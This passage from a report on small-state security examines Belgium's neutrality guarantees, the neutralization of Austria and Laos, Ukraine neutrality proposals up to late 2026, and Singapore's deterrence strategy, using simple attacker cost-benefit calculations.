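The guarantee did more to help restore Belgium. In February 1916, Britain, France and Russia promised to restore its independence and invite it to the peace conference, and they made its restoration a condition of any negotiations. But King Albert feared a stalemate followed by separate peace deals, and he allowed a confidant to sound out the Germans. Belgium recovered its independence and territory after the Allies won in 1918.

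Some Belgian statesmen argued that the system of 1839 had not failed, because Britain had come to Belgium's rescue and the country, as a wronged neutral, had won sympathy that an ally might not have received. Critics answered that the guarantee had encouraged Belgians to neglect their army. Belgium adopted general conscription only in 1913. Palo blames this neglect more on domestic politics than on neutrality, citing Catholic antimilitarism, Liberal thrift and Socialist hostility to the army.

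He also argues that only a military strategy designed to block the German advance could have prevented the invasion. That would have required a close alliance with France or Britain, which Belgium's status forbade and few Belgians wanted. British and Belgian officers had held secret talks in 1906 and 1912, but these produced no agreement. In 1914 German troops in Brussels found papers about the talks, and Germany published them as proof that Belgium had never really been neutral.

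### The return to independence, 1936–40

After the war Belgium gave up permanent neutrality and in 1920 made a military agreement with France. Many Dutch-speaking Belgians feared it would drag them into French wars. Belgium also signed the Locarno treaty of 1925, in which Britain and Italy guaranteed Germany's western borders. In March 1936 German troops breached that treaty by entering the demilitarized Rhineland, next to Belgium, and no guarantor tried to drive them out.

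Belgium had ended the French agreement that same month. On 14 October King Leopold III told his ministers that the country should stay out of its neighbours' quarrels and arm itself to do so. In April 1937 Britain and France released Belgium from its Locarno duties and promised to defend it without asking for help in return. Palo notes that this closely resembled a 1915 proposal by Belgium's foreign minister, Eugène Beyens. That October, Germany promised to respect Belgian territory unless Belgium joined military action against Germany.

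The weakness of a one-way guarantee was that armies that have to meet an invader in another country must know in advance which roads, railways and positions they will use. In 1906 the French had warned Grey that Britain could not give them armed support in a crisis, even if it wished to, unless officers had talked beforehand. Yet Belgium refused formal staff talks with France and Britain. It did not want to give Germany a pretext or reopen the quarrel at home, and it remembered the captured papers of 1914. Some information still reached the French privately during the winter of 1939–40.

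On 10 January 1940 a German aircraft made a forced landing in eastern Belgium. An officer on board was carrying plans for an attack through Belgium and the Netherlands, and failed to burn them all. The Belgian government alerted France and Britain but would not let their troops in before an attack. When the Belgian chief of staff had the barriers on the French border opened, his superiors reversed the order and he lost his post.

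In February the Germans adopted a new plan, with the main thrust through the wooded hills of the Ardennes. The loss of the papers may have contributed, but some German generals had been pressing for the change since the autumn.

Germany invaded Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands on 10 May. Belgium asked for help, and French and British troops crossed the border the same day. They needed the Belgians to hold the Albert Canal for several days while they took up positions along the river Dyle, but German airborne troops captured two of the canal's bridges within hours. Farther south, German tanks came through the Ardennes, crossed the Meuse at Sedan on 13 May and reached the Channel a week later, cutting off the Allied armies in Belgium. The Belgian army surrendered on 28 May.

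Belgium's refusal to hold staff talks weakened its defence. French troops found some of the defences in central Belgium unfinished or in the wrong place. In the Ardennes, Belgian light infantry blocked roads and then withdrew northwards as ordered, without a joint plan with the French cavalry arriving from the south. Delaying the German advance there for longer might have mattered a great deal.

Even so, talks alone would probably not have saved Belgium. The Germans made their decisive breakthrough against French troops in France, and better positions on the Dyle would mainly have strengthened a front that the Germans did not need to break. Admitting the Allies in January might have changed more, because they would have had months to prepare and Germany had not yet adopted the new plan. It would also have ended any chance of staying out of the war. That chance was very small, since Hitler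 had ordered preparations for the attack in October 1939, but the Belgian government did not know how small it was.

### What a guarantee can do

A guarantee can deter an attack, bring aid once an attack has begun, or help restore the state after a war. Belgium's record on these three differs sharply.

| Year | Deterrence | Help after the attack | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | Succeeded, with new treaties | Not needed | Not needed |
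| 1914 | Failed | Came, but too late to prevent occupation | Achieved in 1918 |
| 1940 | Failed | Came the same day; Belgium fell in 18 days | Achieved in 1944–45 |

Whether an occupied state regains its independence depends on its guarantor's side winning the war. France fell soon after Belgium in 1940, and the liberation of 1944 owed as much to the United States, which had promised Belgium nothing, as to Britain. A government that relies on a guarantee should therefore plan for occupation as well as defence, and decide in advance who will govern from abroad.

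Several signs suggest that a guarantee is weakening:

- A guarantor's ministers begin to explain when they would not have to act, as Derby did in 1867.
- A guarantor avoids a direct question about whether it will respect the agreement, as Germany did in July 1914.
- A neighbour's war plans come to depend on the territory. New railways towards the border, or strong fortifications on every other route, are visible evidence of this.
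- The guarantor has no troops, route or joint plan that would bring help before the country falls.
- Talk shifts from keeping the state neutral during a war to restoring it afterwards. In July 1914 Germany sounded out Britain on exactly that exchange, and Grey refused.
- Guarantors let a breach of a related promise pass, as they did in the Rhineland in 1936.
- The small state treats the guarantee as a reason to postpone its own defences.

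## Neutrality agreed by the great powers: Austria, Laos and the proposals for Ukraine

The great powers used neutralization again during the Cold War, with opposite results. Austria became permanently neutral in 1955 without the kind of guarantee Belgium had received in 1839, and no one has invaded it since. In 1962 thirteen states promised to respect the neutrality of Laos, but North Vietnam kept troops there from the start and the United States later bombed the country for more than eight years. Since 2022 negotiators have discussed several forms of permanent neutrality for Ukraine, and advocates of neutrality often name Austria as the model.

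### How Austria ended its occupation

The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union occupied Austria in 1945, each in its own zone, but the country had a single elected government from the end of that year. Talks on a treaty to end the occupation began in 1947 and took about 400 meetings, according to Austria in USA's *The U.S. and the Making of the Austrian State Treaty (1946–1955)*.

The main obstacle was Germany. At a conference in Berlin early in 1954, the Western powers offered to sign the Austrian treaty with all the Soviet amendments, as the British prime minister later reminded Parliament (Hansard, 1955). Molotov, again the Soviet foreign minister, replied that Soviet troops must stay in Austria until there was a peace treaty with Germany.

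He dropped this condition in February 1955, when West Germany was about to join NATO. The historian Gehler (2005), in *From Non-alignment to Neutrality*, describes the Austrian settlement as partly a message to the Germans that a neutral country could get rid of its occupiers. Chancellor Julius Raab took a delegation to Moscow in April, and Austria became neutral in three steps:

1. **The Moscow Memorandum, 15 April.** The Austrian delegation promised that Austria would declare perpetual neutrality "of the type maintained by Switzerland", a clause quoted in *Austria’s Permanent Neutrality and the United Nations Organization*. The Soviet side agreed to sign the treaty and withdraw its troops.
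2. **The State Treaty, 15 May.** Austria and the four occupying powers signed a treaty that restored Austrian independence and forbade union with Germany. It did not mention neutrality.
3. **The neutrality law, 26 October.** After the foreign troops had left, the Austrian parliament passed a constitutional law declaring permanent neutrality. Austria undertook to join no military alliance, allow no foreign bases and defend itself "with all means available", according to Austria-Forum's *Neutralität*.

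The Soviet Union had made neutrality a condition for withdrawing its troops, so Austria's choice was free mainly in form. This formal freedom was still useful because the State Treaty did not mention neutrality, so none of the four powers had a treaty right to enforce it or to decide what it required. Austria joined the United Nations within two months of declaring neutrality, long before Switzerland did in 2002, and joined the European Union in 1995.

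The Soviet Union got Western troops out of western Austria. French diplomats pointed out in an April 1955 note, quoted by Gehler, that a neutral Austria next to neutral Switzerland would cut NATO's supply lines between Italy and West Germany. The Soviet Union also received $150 million worth of goods for the factories it handed back. The Western powers got the Red Army out of Austria after ten years, and Britain and France stopped paying for an occupation they could no longer afford. Austria avoided partition and kept its democracy and its trade with the West. The Soviet negotiators also dropped an earlier limit on the size of Austria's army.

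Eisenhower called the treaty the biggest Soviet diplomatic defeat since the war, while the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, thought it a Soviet victory. Gehler considers it a compromise. The Soviet Union failed in its larger aim, since West Germany joined NATO that May.

### Why the powers did not guarantee Austria

In Moscow the Soviet side offered to join a four-power guarantee of Austria's territory, and the Austrians promised to seek one. The Western governments were unwilling because a guarantee would have committed them to defend Austria, where they would have no troops in peacetime, while the Soviet army was next door in Hungary. It would also have given the Soviet Union, as a fellow guarantor, an excuse to send troops back into Austria. In December 1955 the four powers recognized Austria's neutrality, which meant they accepted it without promising to defend it.

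*Neutralization as a Sustainable Approach to Afghanistan* (Cronin 2016), which compares thirteen neutralizations, mistakenly lists Austria as having a binding guarantee from all four powers. This error affects the paper's conclusions about what makes neutralization work.

Events in Hungary soon showed how much neutrality depended on Soviet consent. Many Hungarians admired the Austrian settlement, and on 1 November 1956, during the revolution, Prime Minister Imre Nagy declared Hungary neutral. Three days later the Soviet army attacked Budapest. The Soviet Union had given up one occupation zone in Austria while the West gave up three, but in Hungary it would have lost an ally and a communist government, and the West had no troops there to withdraw in return.

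### What thirteen states agreed about Laos

By 1961 three armed factions were fighting over Laos. North Vietnam and the Soviet Union supported the communist Pathet Lao, the United States supported the right-wing army, and Prince Souvanna Phouma led the neutralists. Neither superpower wanted a large war in a landlocked, mountainous country. In February 1962 the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, said his aim was a government with "a reasonable chance of remaining neutral and independent", according to *The Unraveling of the 1962 Geneva Accord*.

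The factions formed a coalition under Souvanna in June. The Pathet Lao received four cabinet posts, the right four and the neutralists eleven, but each faction kept its own army and territory. In Geneva on 23 July, thirteen states signed the Declaration on the Neutrality of Laos: Burma, Cambodia, Canada, China, France, India, Poland, Thailand, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States, and North and South Vietnam.

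Laos agreed to join no alliance, allow no foreign bases and let no country use its territory to interfere in another. The thirteen signatories promised to respect its neutrality and not to use its territory to interfere in other countries. All foreign troops had to leave by early October. If anyone broke the agreement, the signatories had to consult Laos and one another but did not have to do anything more.

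Canada, India and Poland staffed an inspection commission. It needed the Lao government's consent to investigate, and its recommendations had to be unanimous, so Poland could block criticism of North Vietnam and Canada could block criticism of the United States. The negotiators had not fully settled what the commission could investigate. According to the US State Department, the American delegation recorded its own interpretation in a secret memorandum, with the agreement of Canada, France and Britain.

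### How the agreement broke down

The United States withdrew its 666 military advisers through the commission's checkpoints by the October deadline. The inspectors counted only 40 North Vietnamese soldiers leaving. Several thousand others stayed, because North Vietnam had been building what became known as the Ho Chi Minh trail through eastern Laos since 1959 to supply the communist forces in South Vietnam. A Soviet negotiator had assured the Americans that Moscow would make the communist states comply, but it had little control over North Vietnam.

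Kennedy had promised Souvanna that he would support Laos's "independence and neutrality", in a joint statement published by the American Presidency Project. But the CIA went on supplying a secret army of Hmong, a people of the Lao highlands, which eventually grew to about 30,000 men. The CIA used civilian aircraft and staff because the agreement forbade military ones. Souvanna publicly upheld the agreement but privately accepted this help against the North Vietnamese, who denied having any troops in Laos.

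The coalition lasted less than a year in practice. In April 1963 a gunman killed the foreign minister, the Pathet Lao ministers left the capital, and fighting resumed. From December 1964 to 1973, American aircraft flew about 580,000 bombing missions over Laos, a country of fewer than three million people, and dropped some two million tons of bombs. The bombing was meant to cut the Ho Chi Minh Trail and support the Hmong and government forces. The bombs included about 270 million small cluster munitions, and many of those that failed to explode are still in the ground. The Pathet Lao took full control in 1975.

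Cronin argues that the agreement still served American interests for a time, because it kept the superpowers from fighting each other over Laos and meant Kennedy did not have to send in an army. Both points are plausible. They are also a warning to small states that an agreement can achieve what its great-power sponsors wanted and still leave the neutral country in ruins.

### What separated the two cases

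The best-known early study is *Neutralization and World Politics* by Black and Falk (1968), written with Klaus Knorr and Oran Young. It treats neutralization as a way to restrain powers competing over the same area, and examines the conditions for establishing and maintaining it. The four had already written a study for the US Senate on neutralizing South Vietnam. According to a newspaper report, *Neutralisation Favoured*, they acknowledged the argument that neutrality might fail to stop covert aggression and might even help it. This was happening in Laos at the time.

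According to Harpviken's review, a later book by the Afghan diplomat Nasir Andisha adds more conditions: domestic cohesion, military and economic capacity, undisputed borders and an absence of armed groups that operate across them. The table below uses four conditions drawn from this literature.

| Condition | Austria in 1955 | Laos in 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement inside the country | One elected government; both main parties supported the settlement | Three factions, each with its own army |
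| Control of its territory | All foreign troops left before the law passed | North Vietnamese troops stayed in the east |
| Low value to either side's war | No war nearby; each side could manage without it | Supply route for the war in South Vietnam |
| Violations that others can see and punish | An invasion would have been obvious and risked a wider war | Hidden by forest and secrecy; only consultation required |

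The third and fourth conditions depend on each other. Suppose a power that broke the agreement would lose 20 if the others caught and punished it, and that the chance of this is 50%. The expected loss is 10, enough to deter a power that would gain only 5. But if the power would gain 30, because it needs the territory to supply its army in a war next door, it will break the agreement even if it is certain to be punished. Better inspectors would have exposed North Vietnam's troops in Laos, but North Vietnam would probably still not have given up the Ho Chi Minh Trail.

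Cronin disputes the first condition. She finds no relationship between a history of domestic conflict and the failure of neutrality, noting that Switzerland had a long record of civil war and that Austria had serious unrest and two attempted coups. But Austria had put its conflict behind it by 1955, whereas Laos still had several armies with foreign patrons when it signed.

She also concludes that the great powers must commit to an enforceable guarantee. Austria is one of her five successes, but the entry for its guarantee is wrong, and correcting it weakens her case. Her count of successes is also questionable, because she includes Liège, which was neutral for 26 years from 1492, but treats Belgium, which was neutral for more than 80, as an eventual failure. Her comparison covers thirteen very different cases, some of them single cities, so it can suggest what to look for but can't show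 that any one condition is necessary.

Governments can also change some of these conditions. Harpviken criticizes Andisha for paying too little attention to this, noting that Austria and Switzerland both needed years of diplomacy to win support for their neutrality.

### Ukraine before 2022

In July 1990, while Ukraine was still a Soviet republic, its parliament declared that the country intended to become a permanently neutral state outside military blocs, but no treaty followed. *The Curse of Security Guarantees for Ukraine*, published by the Hungarian research institute HIIA, notes that Ukraine never received the international recognition that permanent neutrality requires.

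Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its soil in return for the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. According to USIP, an American peace institute, Ukraine had wanted a binding guarantee like Belgium's but received only "assurances". In 2008 NATO declared that Ukraine would become a member but set no date.

Under President Viktor Yanukovych, parliament passed a law in 2010 that committed Ukraine to stay outside military blocs. The same year he extended Russia's lease on its naval base in Crimea to 2042. The non-bloc law was still in force when Russian troops, some of them from that base, seized Crimea in early 2014. Ukraine's new prime minister said in March that joining NATO was not on the agenda. Fighting began in the Donbas, in the east, a few weeks later. Parliament repealed the non-bloc law in December 2014 by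 303 votes to 8, and in 2019 it wrote the goal of NATO membership into the constitution.

USIP argues that non-alignment made the 2014 invasion easier. That is hard to show, because the army had been neglected for years and a non-aligned state can still arm itself. Still, the invasion rules out the claim that Russia leaves Ukraine alone as long as Ukraine stays out of NATO. Supporters of neutrality can reply that the 2010 law was a poor test, since any parliament could repeal it and NATO had not withdrawn its promise of membership. A treaty would fix both problems.

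### The Istanbul draft of 2022

Russian and Ukrainian negotiators came closest to such a treaty in the weeks after the full-scale invasion. Their communiqué of March 2022, reproduced in Weltwoche's *Main Provisions of the Treaty on Ukraine's Security Guarantees* (2022), proposed that Ukraine become permanently neutral and non-nuclear under international guarantees that would not cover Crimea or parts of the Donbas. A draft of 15 April named Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States as guarantors, with Belarus and Turkey in brackets. The main texts appear to be genuine. NIDS, a Japanese defence research institute, notes that two separate investigations confirmed them with the negotiating parties.

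The two sides disagreed about what would happen if Russia attacked again. Ukraine wanted each guarantor to help it, by force if necessary, after at most three days of consultation. In the April draft, Russia added that the guarantors could act only if all of them, including Russia, agreed. The New York Times considered this demand an important reason the talks stalled, according to Babel's *The NYT published a draft of the peace agreement*. Public International Law & Policy Group's *The Istanbul Communique* (2024) calls it unthinkable to give the aggressor a veto. The Russian proposal amounted to the collective guarantee that Lord Derby had described in 1867.

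In an earlier draft, published by Le Grand Continent (2025), Ukraine wanted its neutrality to depend on the guarantors keeping their promises, while Russia insisted that it be unconditional. Russia's terms would have kept Ukraine neutral even if no one came to its aid. Russia also wanted to limit the Ukrainian army to 85,000 soldiers, while Ukraine proposed a limit of 250,000.

The talks had other problems. Ukraine had named the United States and Britain as guarantors before either had agreed to fight Russia on its behalf. The discovery that Russian troops had killed hundreds of civilians in Bucha made compromise harder, and Russia's retreat from Kyiv gave Ukrainians hope of winning.

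### The terms reported in late 2026

American negotiators were preparing a new peace package in October 2026. NV's *U.S. and Europe draft new four-point Ukraine peace plan* (2026) summarized a Washington Post column that listed reconstruction money, an energy agreement, a ceasefire along the front line and an American and European promise to respond militarily to another attack. An American official compared this promise to Article 5, NATO's mutual defence clause. Ten days later, Meduza's *US peace plan would offer Ukraine EU membership* (2026) relayed a report that Ukraine would drop its bid to join NATO in exchange for EU membership and investment. Under that plan, the part of the Donetsk region that Ukraine still held would become a demilitarized zone.

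Staying out of NATO would make Ukraine non-aligned, but not necessarily neutral. A country that relies on American and European forces to defend it looks more like an ally outside NATO. Ukraine and Russia disagree most about whether those forces could be stationed in Ukraine before an attack. The Ukrainian magazine Focus reported on 20 November that Zelensky wanted foreign troops there, and that Ukrainian analysts feared another Budapest Memorandum without them. Russia rejected any foreign troops or NATO presence, according to the Russian newspaper Izvestia.

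Russia widened its demands when it met Ukraine and the United States in Abu Dhabi on 10 November. According to YAC News' *Russia demands talks on crippling NATO before Ukraine ceasefire* (2026), it wanted to discuss pulling NATO back to its 1997 positions before any ceasefire. Most of the countries this would affect are small states that joined NATO for protection against Russia.

The Brussels Times' *Ukraine peace talks urged as EU, NATO, and US officials push* (2026) reported that American, European and Ukrainian officials discussed guarantees again on 4 December and said they were ready for talks. On 7 December, NV's *Russia’s refusal to engage brings Ukraine peace talks to a standstill* (2026) quoted NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte, as blaming the deadlock on Russia's refusal to take part.

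### Whether Austria is a good model for Ukraine

In *A framework for peace in Ukraine*, the American economist Sachs (2026) argues that Ukraine should follow Austria's example. Ukraine would adopt neutrality in a constitutional law, admit no foreign bases, keep its own army and pursue EU membership. NATO would withdraw its 2008 promise of membership to Ukraine. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would jointly guarantee the settlement.

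Some Ukrainians support the idea. *The Curse of “Security Guarantees” for Ukraine*, a study by the Ukrainian institute UIAMP, argues that a neutral Ukraine with enforceable guarantees would not be a "shameful defeat". Neutrality would reduce V in the earlier calculation to the extent that Russia's aim in Ukraine is to keep NATO out. Ukraine would be giving up NATO membership, but the alliance has shown little sign of granting it soon.

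The most serious Ukrainian objection is that Russia wants more than neutrality. It has annexed Ukrainian provinces, and in 2022 it also demanded changes to Ukrainian laws on language and history. If Russia values the land or control of the government for its own sake, neutrality removes only a small part of V. If the deal also requires Ukraine to shrink its army or give up fortified towns in Donetsk, it raises p and lowers C, which is the commitment problem the Finns faced in 1939.

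Sachs's guarantee has the same defect as the Istanbul draft. Under his plan, the guarantors would respond to a serious violation by consulting each other and referring it to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. The signatories of the Laos agreement had promised little more than consultation. With satellites, a large invasion would be much easier to detect now than North Vietnamese troops were in the forest, so the difficulty would be punishing it.

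The comparison with Austria is weakest on territory. The Soviet Union withdrew all its troops from Austria before the Austrian parliament voted for neutrality. Under Sachs's proposal, Russia would leave some areas in the north and south but keep most of the territory it holds, behind an armistice line, while Ukraine would withdraw its troops from Donetsk. Ukraine also matters to both sides in the war, because the war is about Ukraine.

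Ukraine comes closest to Austria on the first condition. It has an elected government and a single army, and the Russian-backed forces that resembled the Pathet Lao operate only in the areas Russia occupies. But its people would also have to accept neutrality, and the constitution commits the country to seeking NATO membership. An amendment needs 300 of the 450 votes in parliament, and the constitution forbids amendments under martial law. As in Austria, the other side would have to act before parliament could lawfully adopt neutrality. Russia would have to stop fighting for long enough for Ukraine to lift martial law.

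## Making an attack too costly: Singapore

Singapore's leaders decided in the 1960s to plan as if no other country would defend them, whereas Ukraine's negotiators want a firm promise that others will fight if Russia attacks again. Singapore built armed forces meant to make any attack do the attacker more harm than good. No state has attacked it since it became independent in 1965. How much the armed forces contributed to this is uncertain, because over the same years Singapore also made peace with its neighbours, traded with them and let American navy ships stop there.

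### Singapore's position in 1965

Singapore left Malaysia in August 1965, after less than two years as one of its states. It had fewer than two million people on about 580 square kilometres. Much of its water came by pipe from Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait. Malaysia guaranteed the supply agreements at separation, but its prime minister, Tunku Abdul Rahman, told the British high commissioner that he could always put pressure on Singapore by threatening to turn off the water.

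In March 1965, while Singapore was still part of Malaysia, two Indonesian marines bombed MacDonald House, an office building in the city, and killed three people. The bombing was part of Confrontation, a campaign of raids and sabotage against Malaysia by Indonesia, a country of about 100 million people.

According to *Withdrawal of British Forces*, a page on the government history site SG101, Singapore had two regular infantry regiments, a volunteer corps and two wooden boats, and depended on Britain for protection. Goh Keng Swee, the defence minister, told parliament in December 1965 that without the British any neighbour within a thousand miles could easily overrun the island.

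In July 1967 Britain announced that it would withdraw its forces from Singapore by the mid-1970s, and six months later moved the date up to 1971. The CIA memorandum *Singapore* (1968) reported that the British bases covered 12 per cent of the island, generated a fifth of its GDP and directly employed 54,000 people. Prime Minister Lee Kuan Yew threatened to disrupt British shipping and went to London to protest. According to the National Library Board's *British withdrawal from Singapore*, he won a nine-month delay, and Britain agreed to a £50 million loan, the free transfer of key assets, and help with air defence and military training.

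### The poisonous shrimp

Lee described his strategy in a 1966 speech at the University of Singapore. He quoted a proverb in which big fish eat small fish and small fish eat shrimps, then added that some shrimps are poisonous: "If you eat them, you will get digestive upsets" (Ong and Lay, 2018, *S'pore must be a 'poisonous shrimp' to survive*).

A poisonous shrimp cannot stop a fish from eating it, so it is safe only if the fish expects to be poisoned. In the earlier calculation, this strategy raises C, the attacker's losses, but leaves p, its chance of success, almost unchanged. Suppose that p = 0.95, V = 60 and B, the attacker's gain from peace, is 25. If C is 10, war is worth 0.95 × 60 − 10 = 47, which is more than B, so the attacker goes to war. If the defenders can raise C to 40, war is worth only 17, so it does not attack.

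### Conscripts, advisers and money

Goh first planned a regular army of twelve battalions. Lee preferred a small standing army with large trained reserves, and the defence ministry's history *Creating the Singapore Armed Forces* records that he persuaded Goh. A large regular army would have strained the country's finances and taken workers from its industries. *In Remembrance Lee Kuan Yew*, in the armed forces' magazine Pioneer, adds that Lee wanted to involve as many people as possible while patriotic feeling was strong.

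Singapore's parliament passed the conscription law on 14 March 1967, four months before Britain announced its decision to withdraw. SG101 says that the withdrawal forced the government to push ahead with conscription, but the government was already worried about its neighbours, and the British departure made conscription more urgent. The first 900 full-time conscripts reported in August 1967, and the rest of the 9,000 eligible men served part-time.

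Several governments refused to help train the new army, but Israel agreed. Its chief adviser arrived in late 1965, according to MINDEF's *Setting Up SAFTI*, an account of the officers' training school. Malaysia and Indonesia have Muslim majorities, so Singapore tried to hide the Israelis' presence. They were known as "Mexicans", according to the National Archives of Singapore's catalogue entry for a British file, *Israel Political Relations. Singapore* (1968).

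Men still serve about two years full-time and then train as reservists. According to *Speech by Minister for Defence, Mr Chan Chun Sing* (Chan, 2026), 250,000 reservists could mobilize.

The government has budgeted S$24.9 billion (about US$19.5 billion) for defence in the financial year 2026, which is 3.0 per cent of GDP and 18 per cent of all ministry spending, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Analysis of Revenue and Expenditure* (2026). The share of GDP has stayed between 2.4 and 3.0 per cent since 2020. Chan told parliament that he avoids a "feast-and-famine approach" and expects defence spending to grow in line with the economy. Steady spending helps deterrence because new weapons and trained crews take years to prepare, and a rival could exploit a gap left by earlier cuts.

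### Total Defence

In 1984 Singapore adopted Total Defence, modelled on Swedish and Swiss practice. It began with five pillars. According to the communications and defence ministries' *Total Defence Strengthened with Addition of Digital Defence as the Sixth Pillar* (2019), the government added a sixth, digital defence, on 15 February 2019. That date is the anniversary of Singapore's surrender to Japan in 1942. The middle column of the table below follows the definitions on the government's Total Defence website.

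| Pillar | What it covers | Weakness it is meant to reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Military | Regulars and conscripts, with the nation's support | An attacker's hope of a quick victory |
| Civil | Spotting threats, responding to them and recovering | Panic and heavy casualties in a crowded city |
| Economic | A competitive economy that can recover from a crisis | Dependence on imported food, fuel and water |
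| Social | Trust among people of different races and religions | Tension between the Chinese majority and the minorities |
| Psychological | The will to defend the country | A belief that resistance is pointless |
| Digital | Being secure, alert and responsible online | Cyberattacks and false information |

The economic pillar matters because a hostile neighbour can do harm without invading. SG101's *Global Incidents* cites the embargo that cut Qatar's main regional trade routes for 43 months, and reports a Singaporean defence minister's warning that the same could happen to Singapore without a strong defence. Qatar withstood the embargo by finding new suppliers and routes, so the example supports economic preparation better than it supports buying weapons. Singapore has taken similar precautions with water by recycling waste water and desalinating seawater, which makes a threat to close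 the pipes from Johor less frightening.

The social pillar has been harder to put into practice. For years after 1967 the government called up few Malays. In 1987 Lee Hsien Loong, then a junior defence minister and later prime minister, said the government kept Malays out of some military posts in case their religion conflicted with their duty to the country. Openly doubting a minority's loyalty in this way takes away some of the benefit of asking everyone to defend the country.

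### Why deterrence by revenge was not enough

The shrimp strategy does not protect Singapore if an enemy attacks anyway. In the example above, the attacker wins 95 times out of 100, so Singapore would probably lose its independence if the attacker's leaders misjudged the situation even once. The Swiss in 1940 could plan to give up the lowlands and fight on from their Alpine redoubt. Singapore, as Chan pointed out, has no hinterland to give early warning and nowhere for its forces to fall back and regroup. A war on the island would also destroy the city they were defending.

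The threat is also hard to believe. Once the attacker has landed in force, further resistance mainly adds to the defenders' losses, and they may prefer to surrender. An attacker that expects them to surrender will estimate C to be much lower than the defenders intended.

The "poisonous shrimp" strategy would harm only an invader, so it offered no defence against a neighbour that cut off Singapore's water and waited. Lee later wrote that he had told Mahathir Mohamad, then Malaysia's deputy prime minister, that Singapore would respond to a cutoff by going to the UN Security Council and, if the shortage became urgent, by sending in troops to restore the flow. To make that threat, Singapore needed forces that could fight outside its own territory.

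Ong and Lay date the change to the 1980s, when the strategy began to emphasize pre-emptive strikes. According to Petir's *LKY's 1966 poisonous shrimp analogy* (2022), on the ruling party's website, the defence ministry compared the forces of the early 1980s to a porcupine and the later, networked forces to a dolphin, agile and able to kill sharks "when provoked". Singapore bought early-warning aircraft, tankers to refuel its fighters, submarines and landing ships. It could then hope to fight an attacker beyond the island and win early, which lowers p as well as raising C. If p in the example falls to 0.5 and C stays at 40, war is worth −10 to the attacker.

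### How neighbours may read such a force

A force that can win early by fighting on a neighbour's land can also start a war there. In August 1991 Malaysia and Indonesia held a joint exercise that included a parachute landing in southern Johor on Singapore's national day. Singapore mobilized troops in response, and each side could describe its own actions as defensive.

Reliance on reservists adds to the danger, because they need time to assemble. Suppose a neighbour could attack before they had assembled, with p = 0.8 and C = 30. A surprise attack would then be worth 0.8 × 60 − 30 = 18 to the neighbour, which is less than the 25 it gains from peace in calm times. But suppose that in a crisis the neighbour sees a 40 per cent chance that Singapore will strike first, in which case the neighbour would lose 50. Holding off is now worth only 0.6 × 25 − 0.4 × 50 = −5, so the surprise attack becomes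 the better choice, even though neither side wanted a war.

Singapore can reduce this risk by mobilizing quickly, so that an attacker gains less from surprise, and by giving its neighbours little reason to expect it to strike first. Reassuring the neighbours is mostly a job for diplomats. The need for reassurance also explains why Singaporean ministers seldom say publicly which country they are arming against, though Lee did so in his books and interviews.

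### Whether deterrence worked

Lee Hsien Loong has claimed that the readiness of Singapore's armed forces was a major reason for the country's peace, and that as a result they have never had to fight a war to defend it (Ng, 2024, *Singapore's security and progress depend on a strong SAF*). The claim may be true, but Singapore would also have stayed at peace if nobody had wanted to attack it.

The order of events suggests that Singapore's army was not what deterred Indonesia in the early years. Confrontation ended in August 1966 because General Suharto had taken power in Jakarta and wanted to rebuild the economy. Singapore's first conscripts reported a year later. In 1968 Singapore hanged the two marines who had bombed MacDonald House, although Suharto had asked for clemency. A crowd in Jakarta wrecked the Singaporean embassy, but Indonesia did not attack. Singapore's army was barely a year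 into its expansion at the time, and British forces were still on the island.

Singapore also needed diplomacy, because its army could not mend relations with Indonesia. Remember Singapore's *Remembering Lee Kuan Yew, the Founding Father of Singapore (1923-2015)* (2015) describes how badly the executions had damaged those relations. Lee repaired them in 1973 by scattering flowers on the marines' graves in Jakarta. The two countries had also founded ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, in 1967 with Malaysia, Thailand and the Philippines. ASEAN does not oblige its members to defend one another, but it gave their leaders regular meetings and a shared interest in keeping quarrels small.

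Trade also raised B for the neighbours. Their exports pass through Singapore's port, and several hundred thousand Malaysians work in the city. Outside powers may have raised C. Under the Five Power Defence Arrangements of 1971, Britain, Australia and New Zealand agreed to consult Malaysia and Singapore if anyone attacked either country. The United States has used Singaporean bases since 1990 without promising to defend Singapore. Chan insists that Singapore cannot rely on anyone's guarantee. But he has also warned that weaker deterrence by the major powers could encourage military adventures, according to CNA's *Erosion of major-power deterrence could spur adventurism, make world more dangerous* (2026). If he is right, other countries' forces have helped keep Singapore safe.

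These explanations are compatible. Chan argues that nobody wants a partner that cannot do its share, and a government that feels secure can risk a gesture like the one Lee made in Jakarta. The armed forces probably contributed little to Singapore's survival before 1971. They more plausibly contributed later, and may have mattered most in disputes over water, in which Malaysian politicians repeatedly made threats but never carried them out. Malaysia also had treaty obligations and trade to consider in those disputes.

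### Kuwait in 1990

Singaporean leaders often cite Kuwait as an example of what happens to a rich state that cannot defend itself. Goh Chok Tong, then defence minister and soon to be prime minister, drew the lesson within weeks of Iraq's invasion. The Straits Times' *Weekly Overseas Edition* (1990) reported that foreign newspapers had criticized him for it and that another minister had replied.

Kuwait had about two million people, most of them foreigners, and an army of fewer than 20,000, while Iraq had about a million men under arms. In July 1990 Iraq massed troops on the border, but the Kuwaitis and most foreign governments took this for pressure in a dispute over oil and debt, and Kuwait did not keep its forces on full alert. Iraq invaded on 2 August and controlled the country within about two days. The emir escaped to Saudi Arabia and led a government in exile.

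Kuwait's weak defences made C low, but the other terms also favoured an attack. Its oil made V very high, and B was low because Saddam Hussein owed Kuwait billions of dollars and blamed its oil production for driving down prices. Singapore has no oil, and much of its value lies in skilled people and foreign firms that would leave if an army arrived. Its neighbours therefore had less reason to attack it than Iraq had to attack Kuwait, regardless of its defences.

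An American-led coalition rescued Kuwait, which also fits badly with the claim in Singapore's 2026 budget speech, *Protect Our Security And Sustainability*, that "no one will come to our rescue" in a crisis. But the rescue took seven months, and the retreating Iraqis set fire to more than 600 oil wells. The coalition had its own interest in the oil, a safe base in Saudi Arabia and an enemy without nuclear weapons. Singapore could not count on a rescuer having all three, and a trading city would find it harder than an oil state to recover from seven months of occupation. A larger Kuwaiti army might not have stopped Iraq, but if it had held part of the country for a week or two, Saddam would have had to consider the risk that American forces would arrive before he had won.

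### What the strategy needs

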